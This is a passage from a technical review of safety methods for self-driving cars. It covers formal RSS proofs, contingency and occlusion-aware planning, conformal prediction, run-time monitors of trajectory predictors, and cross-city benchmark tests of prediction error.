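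*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, software that checks each step of a proof. The proof also applies to code derived from the model. This protects well against mistakes in the algebra or the programming, but it can't show that 8 m/s² is the right limit for how hard the car in front can brake.

A measurement error can also undo the guarantee. Suppose perception measures the front car's speed as 15 m/s when it is 12 m/s. The slower car needs 9 metres to stop instead of 14.1, so the safe gap is 30.8 metres. But the rear car still calculates 25.7 metres and treats that gap as safe. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as the rule requires, the rear car hits it at about 6.4 m/s (14 mph).

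The proof is still correct, because it applies to the speeds entered into the formula. A developer can guard against an error in the speed reading by entering the lowest speed consistent with it. If the reading could be 3 m/s too high, the car would always keep a gap of 30.8 metres, which other drivers would be more likely to move into.

### One first move for several outcomes

RSS and fail-safe trajectories both leave the main planner in control until an intervention is necessary. Proactive contingency planning, as in the earlier cut-in example, instead builds the alternatives into the main plan. Zheng and colleagues represent such a plan as a tree, with a shared trunk and a branch for each outcome.

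Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 metres from a junction where an oncoming driver may turn across its path (the numbers are invented). The driver's intention will become clear in one second. A reactive planner holds its speed until then. If the driver turns, the car has 15 metres left and would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is harder than firm braking on a dry road. A contingency planner might slow down at 2 m/s² during that second. The car would then have 16 metres left at 13 m/s and could stop by braking at 5.3 m/s². If the driver waits instead, the car is one metre further back and 2 m/s slower than it would have been with the reactive planner.

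Slowing at 0.5 m/s² during the first second would be enough to ensure that the car could still stop by braking at 7 m/s². Slowing down more in that second would make a stop gentler but waste time if the driver waits, so the choice depends on how likely the driver is to turn. An error in the predicted probability therefore affects comfort and speed, but not the car's ability to stop.

This advantage disappears if the planner ignores unlikely outcomes to save time or computing power. Zheng and colleagues' general formulation allows a small, chosen risk of failure. They also note that in practice a planner might treat an outcome as settled once its probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. The car then depends on well-calibrated predictions again. The car also has no prepared response to an outcome that its developers never included in the tree.

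### Planning for hidden road users

Pek and Althoff assume that perception detects each obstacle as soon as it comes into view. This assumption does not cover someone still hidden behind a lorry. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three Waymo collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid the other road user. The collisions caused only minor injuries.

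The planner assumes that a vehicle might be anywhere the car can't see, and calculates the reachable set of every such vehicle. It can shrink these sets by using what the car saw earlier. For example, if the first 20 metres of a side street were empty one second ago, a vehicle with a top speed of 15 m/s must still be at least 5 metres from the junction, even if a lorry now blocks the view.

Every 0.2 seconds, the planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds and checks each against two conditions. The "hope" condition requires the car to avoid a collision if visible vehicles move as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The "prepare" condition requires that, from the end of each segment, the car could still brake to a stop without hitting anyone, whatever the visible and hidden vehicles do within their limits. Among the profiles that pass both, the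 planner chooses the one with the best combined score for smoothness and closeness to the desired speed. If no profile passes both, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle, as in Pek and Althoff's method.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill on a single lane. The car started at 14 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, and its view of the road shrank from 50 metres to 15. With the simulation's 5 m/s² braking limit and 0.2-second delay, a car can stop within 15 metres only from about 11 m/s (25 mph) or less. The researchers compared three planners, once with a clear road beyond the crest and once with a stationary vehicle there.

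| Planner | Clear road | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | Stays close to the desired speed | Can't stop in time |
| Ignores them, but has a safety filter that doesn't | Brakes hard after about two seconds, then accelerates rapidly until the filter restricts it again | Stops just in time |
| Plans for them from the start | Slows down early, without needing the filter | Stops in time |

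The filter alone prevents the collision, but it makes the car brake hard on an empty road, which could get it hit from behind. With the third planner, the car prepares for the same hidden vehicle without braking suddenly. This is a good argument for designing the main planner to account for the safety check, instead of leaving the check to override its plans.

The evidence is still thin, since it consists of two versions of one scenario, with no steering and no pedestrians. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car perfectly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight.

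### When the assumptions are wrong

All of these methods, like NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, can approve a path into a pedestrian whom perception has missed, because their calculations don't include her. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin at the edge of the car's view as if it were hidden. That would help if the car slightly overestimated the range of its view, but not if it missed someone in the middle of it. Margins for measurement error protect only people the car has detected.

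A wrong label can also produce a wrong reachable set, because the software uses a separate model of movement limits for each type of road user. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman with the bicycle. A reachable set for a vehicle in the left lane would at least have included a move into the Uber car's lane. A set for a stationary object would have covered only the spot where she was. Developers could guard against this by combining the sets for every plausible label, but the car would then have a larger area to avoid.

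The movement limits may be too low. Pek and Althoff's tests assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². A running child easily exceeds both. Allowing for a child who can run at 5 m/s would be safer, but the car would then have to assume that anyone within 5 metres of the lane could be in it about a second later, and slow down for most people on the pavement.

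Defenders of these methods reply that the limits should follow the law and what road users can reasonably expect of one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values for RSS. That would be better than each company choosing its own, because the public could see and dispute the assumptions. Some limit is unavoidable, since a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't escape another car that swerves into it.

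But limits based on traffic law offer little protection the first time someone breaks a rule. The Prius that hit a Cruise car in 2022 was speeding in a turn lane. Software that relaxed these limits one rule at a time could have allowed for the Prius's speeding and still predicted that it would turn. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own method has a milder version of the same weakness. The limits also suit drivers better than small children, who may not know the rules.

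Legal safety concerns who caused a crash, so guaranteeing it doesn't rule out injuries. Pek and Althoff ignore vehicles behind the car in its own lane because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. Their guarantee therefore still holds if the car brakes hard without good reason and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it.

The safe gap also depends on road friction. In the RSS example, it rises from 25.7 to 43.6 metres if ice halves both cars' braking, and to 57.7 metres if only the rear car is on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet, icy and snowy roads, but the car has to know which ones apply. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critique of RSS, treats this as a question of how likely the chosen set of conditions is to include the real ones. For example, a car with the correct setting for a cold, dry road may still meet a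 patch of ice under a bridge.

A developer could enter pessimistic values everywhere, but according to the critique, this kind of uncertainty makes it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much. If the developer assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the last term of the RSS formula would disappear and the safe gap would be almost 40 metres at 34 mph. On a busy road, other drivers would keep filling the gap, and the car would keep dropping back.

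Some evidence suggests that a safety layer needn't make driving feel too cautious. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that people in a study of adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's distance from the one ahead, felt safer and more comfortable with the layer. But following another car is much easier than driving down a street full of pedestrians.

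Contingency planning lets the car be cautious while losing less time, because it can slow slightly now and decide later. It helps less where the uncertainty persists, such as beside a long row of parked vans.

Zheng and colleagues find that engineers usually have formal guarantees for physical hazards, but rely on testing for unfamiliar events and for events the car has to interpret. The Waymo car that moved off after losing sight of a police officer might have avoided its collision if its planner had allowed for hidden vehicles, but it could not have determined from any reachable set that it should still be waiting.

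## Detecting at run time that a prediction cannot be trusted

A reachable set has to include everything a road user could do within the assumed limits, so it soon covers most of the road. A car could leave smaller margins by basing them on how far off its predictions usually are. It would then also need to detect when they get worse than usual, and the predictor may give no sign of this. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) point out that after accuracy has collapsed, predicted paths can still look plausible and the model's stated uncertainty can stay low.

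### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin. A developer runs the predictor on recorded traffic that was not used in training and measures the distance between each pedestrian's predicted position after, say, three seconds and the actual one. The developer then picks an error near the largest, and the planner keeps the car outside a circle of that radius around every new prediction. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes an early planner of this kind.

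With 999 recorded errors and a target of 95%, the radius is the 950th smallest error. If a new case resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th. In general, with n errors and an allowed miss rate α, the developer uses the error with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works for any predictor, because a bad one gets a larger circle. But strict targets need a lot of data. For a 99.9% target, the radius is the largest of 999 errors, and with fewer than 999 the formula gives no finite radius.

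The method achieves its intended coverage, the share of true positions that fall inside the region, when new cases resemble the old ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage closely matched a 95% target after this step. But the circles can be very large. In a driving experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the radius grew from about 1 metre half a second ahead to about 27 metres six seconds ahead. A circle that size can cover a whole junction, so the method is mainly useful for predicting the next second or two.

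Coverage is also only an average. Suppose the regions cover 97% of true positions in the common 95% of cases and 57% in the rare 5%. Overall coverage is still 95%, but the rare cases account for 43% of all misses. If those cases are children running or people crossing outside a crosswalk, the average conceals the errors that matter most. A developer can calibrate separately for such groups, but has to identify them in advance and collect enough errors for each.

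The target also usually applies to one prediction at a time. If a car is tracking ten pedestrians and their errors are independent, all ten will be inside their 95% regions only about 60% of the time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) calibrates its regions to cover all road users and time steps at once, which requires larger regions.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

*A Unified Perspective* also tested a case where the assumption fails. Regions calibrated on straight driving with a 90% coverage target achieved only 66.9% coverage on turns.

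A shift can also make the regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated regions on vehicles travelling below 5 m/s and found that they covered 99.8% of faster ones, against a target of 90%, because the faster vehicles moved more predictably. In another test, the researchers trained the predictor on four pedestrian scenes and calibrated the regions on half of the data from a fifth. Coverage averaged 90.9% across the new scenes. Because the calibration used data from each new scene, this result doesn't show that coverage would hold in a new place without recalibration. It does suggest that a developer entering a new city could restore coverage by recording errors there with human drivers at the wheel, without retraining the predictor.

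Another option is to allow for some shift in advance. If every error might be up to 1 metre larger than in the calibration data, adding 1 metre to the radius restores the guarantee. *A Unified Perspective* also covers cases where a fraction of situations changes arbitrarily. With a 95% target and 3% of situations changing, the developer has to use roughly the 98th percentile of past errors instead of the 95th. Once 5% of situations have changed, no finite radius is enough. The weakness is that the developer has to choose the allowance before knowing what the shift will be. A car driving in snow for the first time may face a shift much larger than the allowance.

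The car's own behaviour can also cause a shift. If it starts leaving pedestrians more room, they may cross in front of it more readily, and the prediction errors recorded earlier would no longer be representative. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes recalibrating repeatedly on data collected with the latest planner until the prediction regions stop changing. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to each plan and recalculates the regions accordingly, which helps only if the simulated people react as real ones would.

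### Regions that widen after a miss

Adaptive versions update the region while the vehicle is moving. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) brought this idea to planning among moving road users, and Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use a version of it on a four-legged robot that walks through crowds. In its simplest form, the rule is

new radius = old radius + η (m − α)

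where m is 1 if the person ended up outside the region and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the radius changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 1 metre, a miss adds 95 centimetres and a success removes 5. Nineteen successes therefore cancel out one miss, and the radius can only stay level if about 5% of predictions miss. The rule needs no assumption that the future resembles the past.

The robot can't check a three-second forecast until three seconds later, so Guo and colleagues keep a separate radius for each forecast length and compare each forecast with the radius that applied when the robot made it. Other researchers have refined the rule for crowds. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) runs several error estimators with different learning rates for each pedestrian and favours whichever has been most accurate. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation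 with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circles with ellipses, because errors under distribution shift can be larger in one direction than in another.

An adaptive region widens only after a miss, which is a serious limitation if the first miss can kill someone. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so the regions could contain every outcome on quiet streets, miss only at junctions and still average 95% coverage.

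Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of time steps in which the robot either failed to track a relevant pedestrian or could find no action that passed its safety check. Unlike Pek and Althoff's induction, the proof doesn't require that a safe fallback always exists. But if the robot often finds no safe action, the limit becomes too high to be of much use.

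### Losing confidence in a model of one person

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Motion Prediction for Real-Time Collision Avoidance*, adjust how far the robot trusts its model of a particular person. Such models typically assume that someone is heading for a goal and gives each possible action a value Q according to how well it serves that goal. The probability of an action is then proportional to

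e^(βQ)

where β expresses how closely the person follows the model. If β is high, the person nearly always takes the best action. If it is zero, all actions are equally likely. The robot starts with a range of possible values for β and updates their probabilities each time the person moves.

As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian can either continue along the pavement or step towards the road, and the value of continuing is 1 higher. With β = 4, she has a 1.8% chance of stepping towards the road. With β = 0.5, the chance is 38%. The car initially assigns a 90% probability to β = 4 and 10% to β = 0.5, so it predicts about a 5% chance of such a step. If she then takes one, the probability it assigns to β = 0.5 rises to 70%, and its predicted chance of another such step rises to 27%. The car therefore allows for more possible paths without identifying why she stepped towards the road.

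This method reacts much faster than one that waits three seconds to check a forecast, and it affects only the person behaving unexpectedly. But it gives no warning about someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts until she runs into the road. It also assigns probability only to actions that the model includes.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much a scene differs from the training data. It could warn of a problem before any prediction has failed, but the evidence that it does so is mixed.

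Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors on VAD, an end-to-end driving model, using 5,119 frames from nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. By this definition, 31% of frames were failures. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5.

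Monitors that measured how unusual the model's internal image and overhead-view features were scored 0.50 and 0.53, so unfamiliarity barely indicated whether the plan was bad. It was more informative for a second model, which draws lane maps, with scores of up to 0.73. Advani and colleagues also trained a monitor on examples of failure, using VAD's internal planning features, and it scored 0.84. But one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.90, and adding the internal features did not improve it.

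Even a score of 0.90 leaves many failures undetected. If the car rejected the riskiest fifth of frames, the failure rate among the rest would fall from 31% to 17%. Some of the monitors' apparent skill also came from recognising that turns are harder than straight roads. A monitor for heading errors scored 0.92 overall, but on sharp curves, where those errors are most common, every monitor performed close to chance. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, which matter more for safety, the best score was about 0.70.

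These are modest results from small monitors on one planning model, and a recording can't show whether a path that differed from the human driver's would have hurt anyone. Still, they suggest that a developer should compare any elaborate monitor with a simple one before relying on it.

An end-to-end model's internal predictions can still affect its driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered three such models' internal predictions about other vehicles and found that the model's plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. For models that write out their reasoning before they drive, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre the model described. This check could catch a model that describes stopping and then plans to continue, but it would miss a wrong prediction if the plan and the description matched.

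### Monitors that track recent errors

Guo and Su look for a lasting change in a predictor's errors. They found that these errors normally switch between a low level on routine stretches and a higher one in complicated traffic, so an alarm triggered by every large error would go off often in normal driving. Their monitor instead compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pattern in normal driving. It adds any excess difference to a running total, which can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

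The test shifted recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre on average and at most a metre. This raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The table shows how often each method wrongly flagged normal driving when set to catch 95% of the altered cases.

| Recorded traffic | AUROC of Guo and Su's monitor | Its false alarms | False alarms of the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
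| US highways (NGSIM) | 0.93 | 24% | 36% |
| Boston and Singapore (nuScenes) | 0.89 | 31% | 43% |
| Dense traffic in Beijing (ApolloScape) | 0.84 | 39% | 51% |

Methods that judged each error separately did worse still, with false-alarm rates of 57% to 78%. The new monitor is clearly better, but its alarms are not reliable enough to justify stopping a car. Suppose that one in every 1,000 stretches of highway driving involves a real shift. At a false-alarm rate of 24%, only about one alarm in 250 would be genuine. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real shifts. The altered paths also stand in for real snow, sensor faults and unusual behaviour, which may be easier or harder to detect.

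### Errors that would change the car's decision

Many prediction errors, like many perception errors, do not change how the car should drive, so an alarm about them is useless. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) showed this by adding noise to the predictions that a planner relied on. Planning success depended almost entirely on errors in the quantities relevant to the decision, and varied by up to 60 percentage points between models with the same total error.

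Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, had earlier proposed using regret to find the important errors. After a drive, their method replays the scene with what other people actually did and calculates how probable each of the car's possible actions would have been under its own planner. Regret is the probability of the best action minus that of the action the car took. In one scene, the car predicted that a stopped truck would move off, changed lanes and crashed, for a regret of 0.56. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid nearby traffic, for a regret of 0.34. A simpler measure, based on the planner's reward points, rated the two about equally bad.

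Nakamura and colleagues tested this on 96 simulated 20-second scenes. The scenes with the largest average prediction errors overlapped by only 35% with those that had the highest regret. In one scene that the regret measure did not flag, the predictor kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. An existing alternative compares the outcome of a drive with the range of outcomes the planner predicted. It flagged all 96 scenes, probably because the simulated drivers behaved differently from those in the training data.

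Retraining the predictor on the 20 scenes with the highest regret reduced the collision cost in difficult held-out scenes by 65%, compared with 33% after retraining on 20 random scenes. With only three such held-out scenes, the exact percentages mean little, but it makes sense that the high-regret scenes helped more.

Regret can only be calculated after the fact, so this method helps engineers choose which recordings to study, and the authors leave run-time use to future work. A car could approximate regret while driving by planning again with a few alternative predictions. If the plan for the next second is the same whether the pedestrian waits or crosses, the car can ignore the uncertainty about what she will do. If the plans differ, the car should start preparing for both possibilities.

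### Whether the warning comes in time

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 40 mph with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, had about 0.4 seconds to spare. Guo and Su's monitor took 17.5 time steps on average to detect a shift when the errors followed a normal distribution, compared with 26.9 for the best earlier method at the same false-alarm setting. At ten steps a second, 17.5 steps would take 1.75 seconds, in which the car would travel 31 metres and reach the pedestrian. Each prediction also can't be scored until people have moved, which adds to the delay.

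A monitor like this is therefore of little use against a single wrong prediction. It is better suited to changes that last for minutes or hours, such as snow or a street festival, when its warnings could prompt the company to slow its cars or keep them out of an area. For a pedestrian about to step into the road, the car needs a method that responds within a few tenths of a second, such as confidence-aware prediction or a direct check of the planned path.

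In a simulation in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a monitor was set to slow the car when the driving model's scores did not clearly favour one path, but only after three consecutive warnings. It raised a warning about a pedestrian in the lane, but the warning did not last that long, and the car hit the pedestrian. Requiring repeated warnings is a common way to limit needless braking, but here it kept the monitor from slowing the car. A separate check of whether the path would hit anything, which did not depend on the model being uncertain, rejected the plan in time.

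Adding the uncertainty monitor reduced the share of 160 simulated routes that the car completed successfully from 63.8% to 46.3%, probably because the car slowed down too often to finish. *AutoAgent0* built this version itself as a comparison for its own system, and a better-tuned monitor might lower the success rate less.

### What the car should do next

Because most warnings are weak evidence, the first response should do little harm if the warning is false. Easing off the accelerator or leaving more room gives the car more time and delays it by only a second or two. The car can also widen its prediction regions and plan for several outcomes, and brake hard only if a direct check finds a collision ahead. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar combination, with a planner that keeps several options available and a separate filter that enforces the safety limits.

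How often the car uses its fallback then becomes an important measure. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* that developers should report it alongside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful. *AutoAgent0* reports the fallback rate for a system that adds a set of checks to an existing driving model. The researchers tested the system in simulation on routes with unusual hazards, adding one part at a time.

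| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route | Fallbacks per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | none available |
| With path checks, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 | not reported |
| With corrected perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

Checking paths and braking prevented most collisions, but the car then often got stuck. Even with better perception, it used its fallback once every 18 metres. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, cut this to once every 49 metres and got more cars to their destination, but nearly tripled the collisions. A developer who reported only completed routes would hide that increase. The fallback rates would be far too high for a taxi service, although ordinary streets have far fewer hazards than these routes.

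The system also needs time to choose a recovery manoeuvre with the help of a language model. Requests to the default model took a median of 4.7 seconds, and the simulator paused during each request. On a real road, a car moving at 40 mph would travel about 84 metres in that time, so a faster safety layer would have to start braking before the answer arrived.

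## Benchmark experiments on prediction error in new places and conditions

Warnings raised while a car is driving often come too late to prevent a crash, so developers also try to find out beforehand where a predictor will fail. The method that takes the fewest resources is an open-loop test, in which a developer gives the model the first second or two of recorded traffic and compares its forecast with what people did next. Because the test does not require driving a car, one experiment can cover hundreds of thousands of recorded paths, including some from cities that were not in the training data.

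### How benchmarks score a prediction

Suppose a model forecasts a road user's position at T moments. If p̂_t is the predicted position at moment t and p_t the actual one, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between them:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

The final displacement error (FDE) counts only the last moment:

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Most models output several paths, often six, and benchmarks usually score only the one closest to the path actually taken. With k paths, minADE_k is the smallest ADE among them and minFDE_k is the smallest FDE. The miss rate is the share of cases in which minFDE exceeds a limit. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) set that limit at 2 metres in *UniTraj*.

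These scores don't reflect the direction of an error. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist riding beside its lane. If she ends up 2 metres further along the road than predicted, the car still passes her with the same gap, but if she ends up 2 metres to the side, she may be in front of it. The FDE is 2 metres in both cases. Sideways errors aren't always worse, since a car following a braking van has to predict how far along the lane the van will be. *ChairNav* (2026), a study of self-driving wheelchairs, reports sideways error separately because it determines whether the chair stays on the pavement and clears obstacles. Benchmarks for cars could easily do the same.

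Scoring only the best path also makes a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a woman at the kerb steps into the road. One of Model A's six predicted paths ends 0.3 metres from her actual position, but the model gives that path a probability of only 2%, and the other five keep her on the pavement. Model B's best path ends 0.8 metres from her position and has a probability of 60%. Model A has the better minFDE, although its predictions would give a planner little reason to slow down. A variant called brier-minFDE adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to its best path. Model A then scores 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26 and Model B scores 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96, which ranks Model B higher because lower scores are better.

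A model can even improve its score without learning anything about the scene. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested a predictor that ignores the road and extends each road user's current motion. On nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, its FDE was 7.85 metres. A version that made six predictions, by adding a slight turn or some braking or acceleration, had a minFDE of 4.32 metres.

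The effect is probably strongest for pedestrians. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* that best-of-k scores tend to make models look too good in slow scenes. A pedestrian can't get far in three seconds, so six guesses cover much of the area she could reach. The 2-metre limit is also lenient over such short distances. If a model predicts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb and she steps 1.9 metres into the road, the prediction doesn't count as a miss.

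### Vehicle prediction in a new place

Feng and colleagues converted three datasets of recorded driving into a common format, trained models on each, and tested every model on all three. The models received two seconds of a vehicle's motion and predicted the next six seconds. The table gives the brier-minFDE (lower is better) of MTR, which came first in Waymo's 2022 prediction challenge.

| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
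|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 paths) | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Some collections are harder to predict than others, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same column. On Waymo's recordings, the model trained on nuScenes scored 7.38, while the one trained on Waymo's own data scored 2.13. Since the probability penalty can't exceed 1, the nuScenes-trained model's best path must have ended at least 4 metres further from the true endpoint on average. The two other models in the study showed the same pattern.

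Dataset size explains only part of this. When Feng and colleagues cut each training set to 30,000 samples, AutoBot, a smaller model, still did best across the three datasets after training on Waymo's data. That dataset has about twice as many turns as the other two, so varied driving probably helps more than extra hours of driving straight.

Differences in recording and labelling between the datasets could also account for some of the drop. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues compared cities within nuPlan, using AutoBot and 10,000 samples from each city.

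| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Singapore drives on the left, which helps to explain why the model trained there did so badly in Pittsburgh. But even between the two American cities, results depended on the direction of transfer. The Pittsburgh model did almost as well in Boston as the local one, while the Boston model's score in Pittsburgh was about 70% worse than the local model's. Success in transferring a model from one city to another is therefore weak evidence that a model trained in the second city would work in the first.

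Training on pooled data has since narrowed the gap. Bouzidi and colleagues trained MTR on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, nuPlan. Its minADE rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 metres. This is encouraging, although nuPlan shares Boston and Singapore with nuScenes, one of the four training datasets. The error was 0.94 metres in 50 nuPlan scenes chosen because the car and another road user were heading for the same spot at nearly the same time, so difficult interactions raised this model's error more than the unfamiliar dataset did.

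Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that pooling helps least in the hardest cases. They graded the difficulty of each nuScenes path by how far a simple extrapolation missed it. Pooled training cut MTR's score from 4.52 to 2.97 on moderately difficult paths, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the most difficult ones.

Traffic that differs more from the training data still causes large errors. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used drones to record 17.5 hours of traffic at six places in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars and weave between them. After training on Waymo's recordings, the prediction model MTR had an error of 2.28 on those recordings and 6.71 on the Taiwanese ones. After training on the Taiwanese data, its error there was 0.44.

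That last figure comes from a random split, in which training and test samples come from the same six places. When Chen and colleagues tested the model at places it had not trained on, its score rose 166% to 1.17. Training on the morning rush hour and testing in the late morning made almost no difference. To learn how a model will do at an unfamiliar junction, a developer therefore has to keep whole junctions out of training. The usual nuScenes benchmark doesn't hold out even a whole city. *CityGen* (2026) points out that it trains and tests models in both Boston and Singapore, and proposes training only in Singapore and testing only in Boston.

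A developer may be able to estimate how large prediction errors will be in new conditions before testing any predictor. Westny and colleagues trained a network to summarise traffic scenes as short lists of numbers, and used those lists to measure how much 24 datasets differed from one another. They also trained a predictor on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 combinations. The more the test data differed from the training data, the larger the error tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Differences in average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

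The measure is useful for choosing training data. Choosing a source by this measure gave one of the three best sources for 20 of the 24 datasets, whereas choosing the largest source did so for only five. A company entering a new city could record traffic there with human drivers and check which of its existing data come closest. But a rank correlation only concerns order, so the company can't use it to judge whether the remaining error is small enough to be safe.

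### Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Some models predict only whether a particular pedestrian is about to start crossing. Researchers mostly test them on two datasets filmed from cars. PIE has six hours of video from Toronto, all in clear weather, and JAAD has 346 short clips from North America and Europe.

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven models to predict whether pedestrians would cross, using one dataset, and tested them on another. All of them did much worse on the new dataset, and some did worse than random guesses that matched the share of pedestrians who cross. The ranking also changed, and general video models did about as well as models designed for this task.

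The models' probabilities also became less reliable. With one standard correction, a model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points on the full version of JAAD. When Gesnouin and colleagues averaged the model's output with that of copies trained on other data, the gap grew to 14.2 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction fitted in one place will work in another.

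Landry and Akhloufi (2026) ran a milder test with newer models in *TrajFusionNet+*. They trained each model on the PIE and JAAD datasets together, then tested it on each dataset separately. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of pedestrians who cross that the model catches with the share of its crossing predictions that are correct.

| Model | PIE, trained on PIE | PIE, trained on both | JAAD, trained on JAAD | JAAD, trained on both |
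|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU (2020) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| PCPA (2020) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| A recurrent network (2022) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Part of the drop occurs because the jointly trained models couldn't use the car's speed, which JAAD doesn't give as a number. Removing speed alone lowers TrajFusionNet+'s score on PIE from 0.87 to 0.81, which is more than half of its loss there. On JAAD, removing speed accounts for only about a quarter of the loss.

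After joint training, even the newest model identified only 74% of the people who crossed on PIE and 62% on JAAD. The recurrent network had the opposite problem on JAAD. It predicted that nearly everyone would cross and was right 20% of the time, so a car that relied on it would keep braking for people on the pavement. All of these models had trained on both datasets, so they might do even worse somewhere new.

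### Altered roads, altered motion and imperfect tracks

Developers can also look for failures by altering recorded scenes. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) reshaped the roads in benchmark scenes within physical limits. Leading models never predicted that a vehicle would leave the road in the original scenes, but reshaping the road made them do so in more than 60% of those scenes. The researchers also found real roads that resembled the altered ones.

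The method searches for a road shape that causes a failure, so the models wouldn't necessarily fail on 60% of new roads. But the result shows that a perfect benchmark score can depend on the benchmark's limited range of roads. Retraining on altered scenes reduced off-road predictions by only 30% to 40%.

Adversarial tests of motion apply the same idea to a road user's past path, searching for a small, physically possible change that makes the forecast wrong. Predictors can be quite sensitive to such changes, as Guo and Su found with half-metre shifts. Few drivers would try to confuse a predictor on purpose, but someone steering around a pothole might move in a similar way. When a predictor fails an adversarial test, it is therefore worth checking how often real people move that way.

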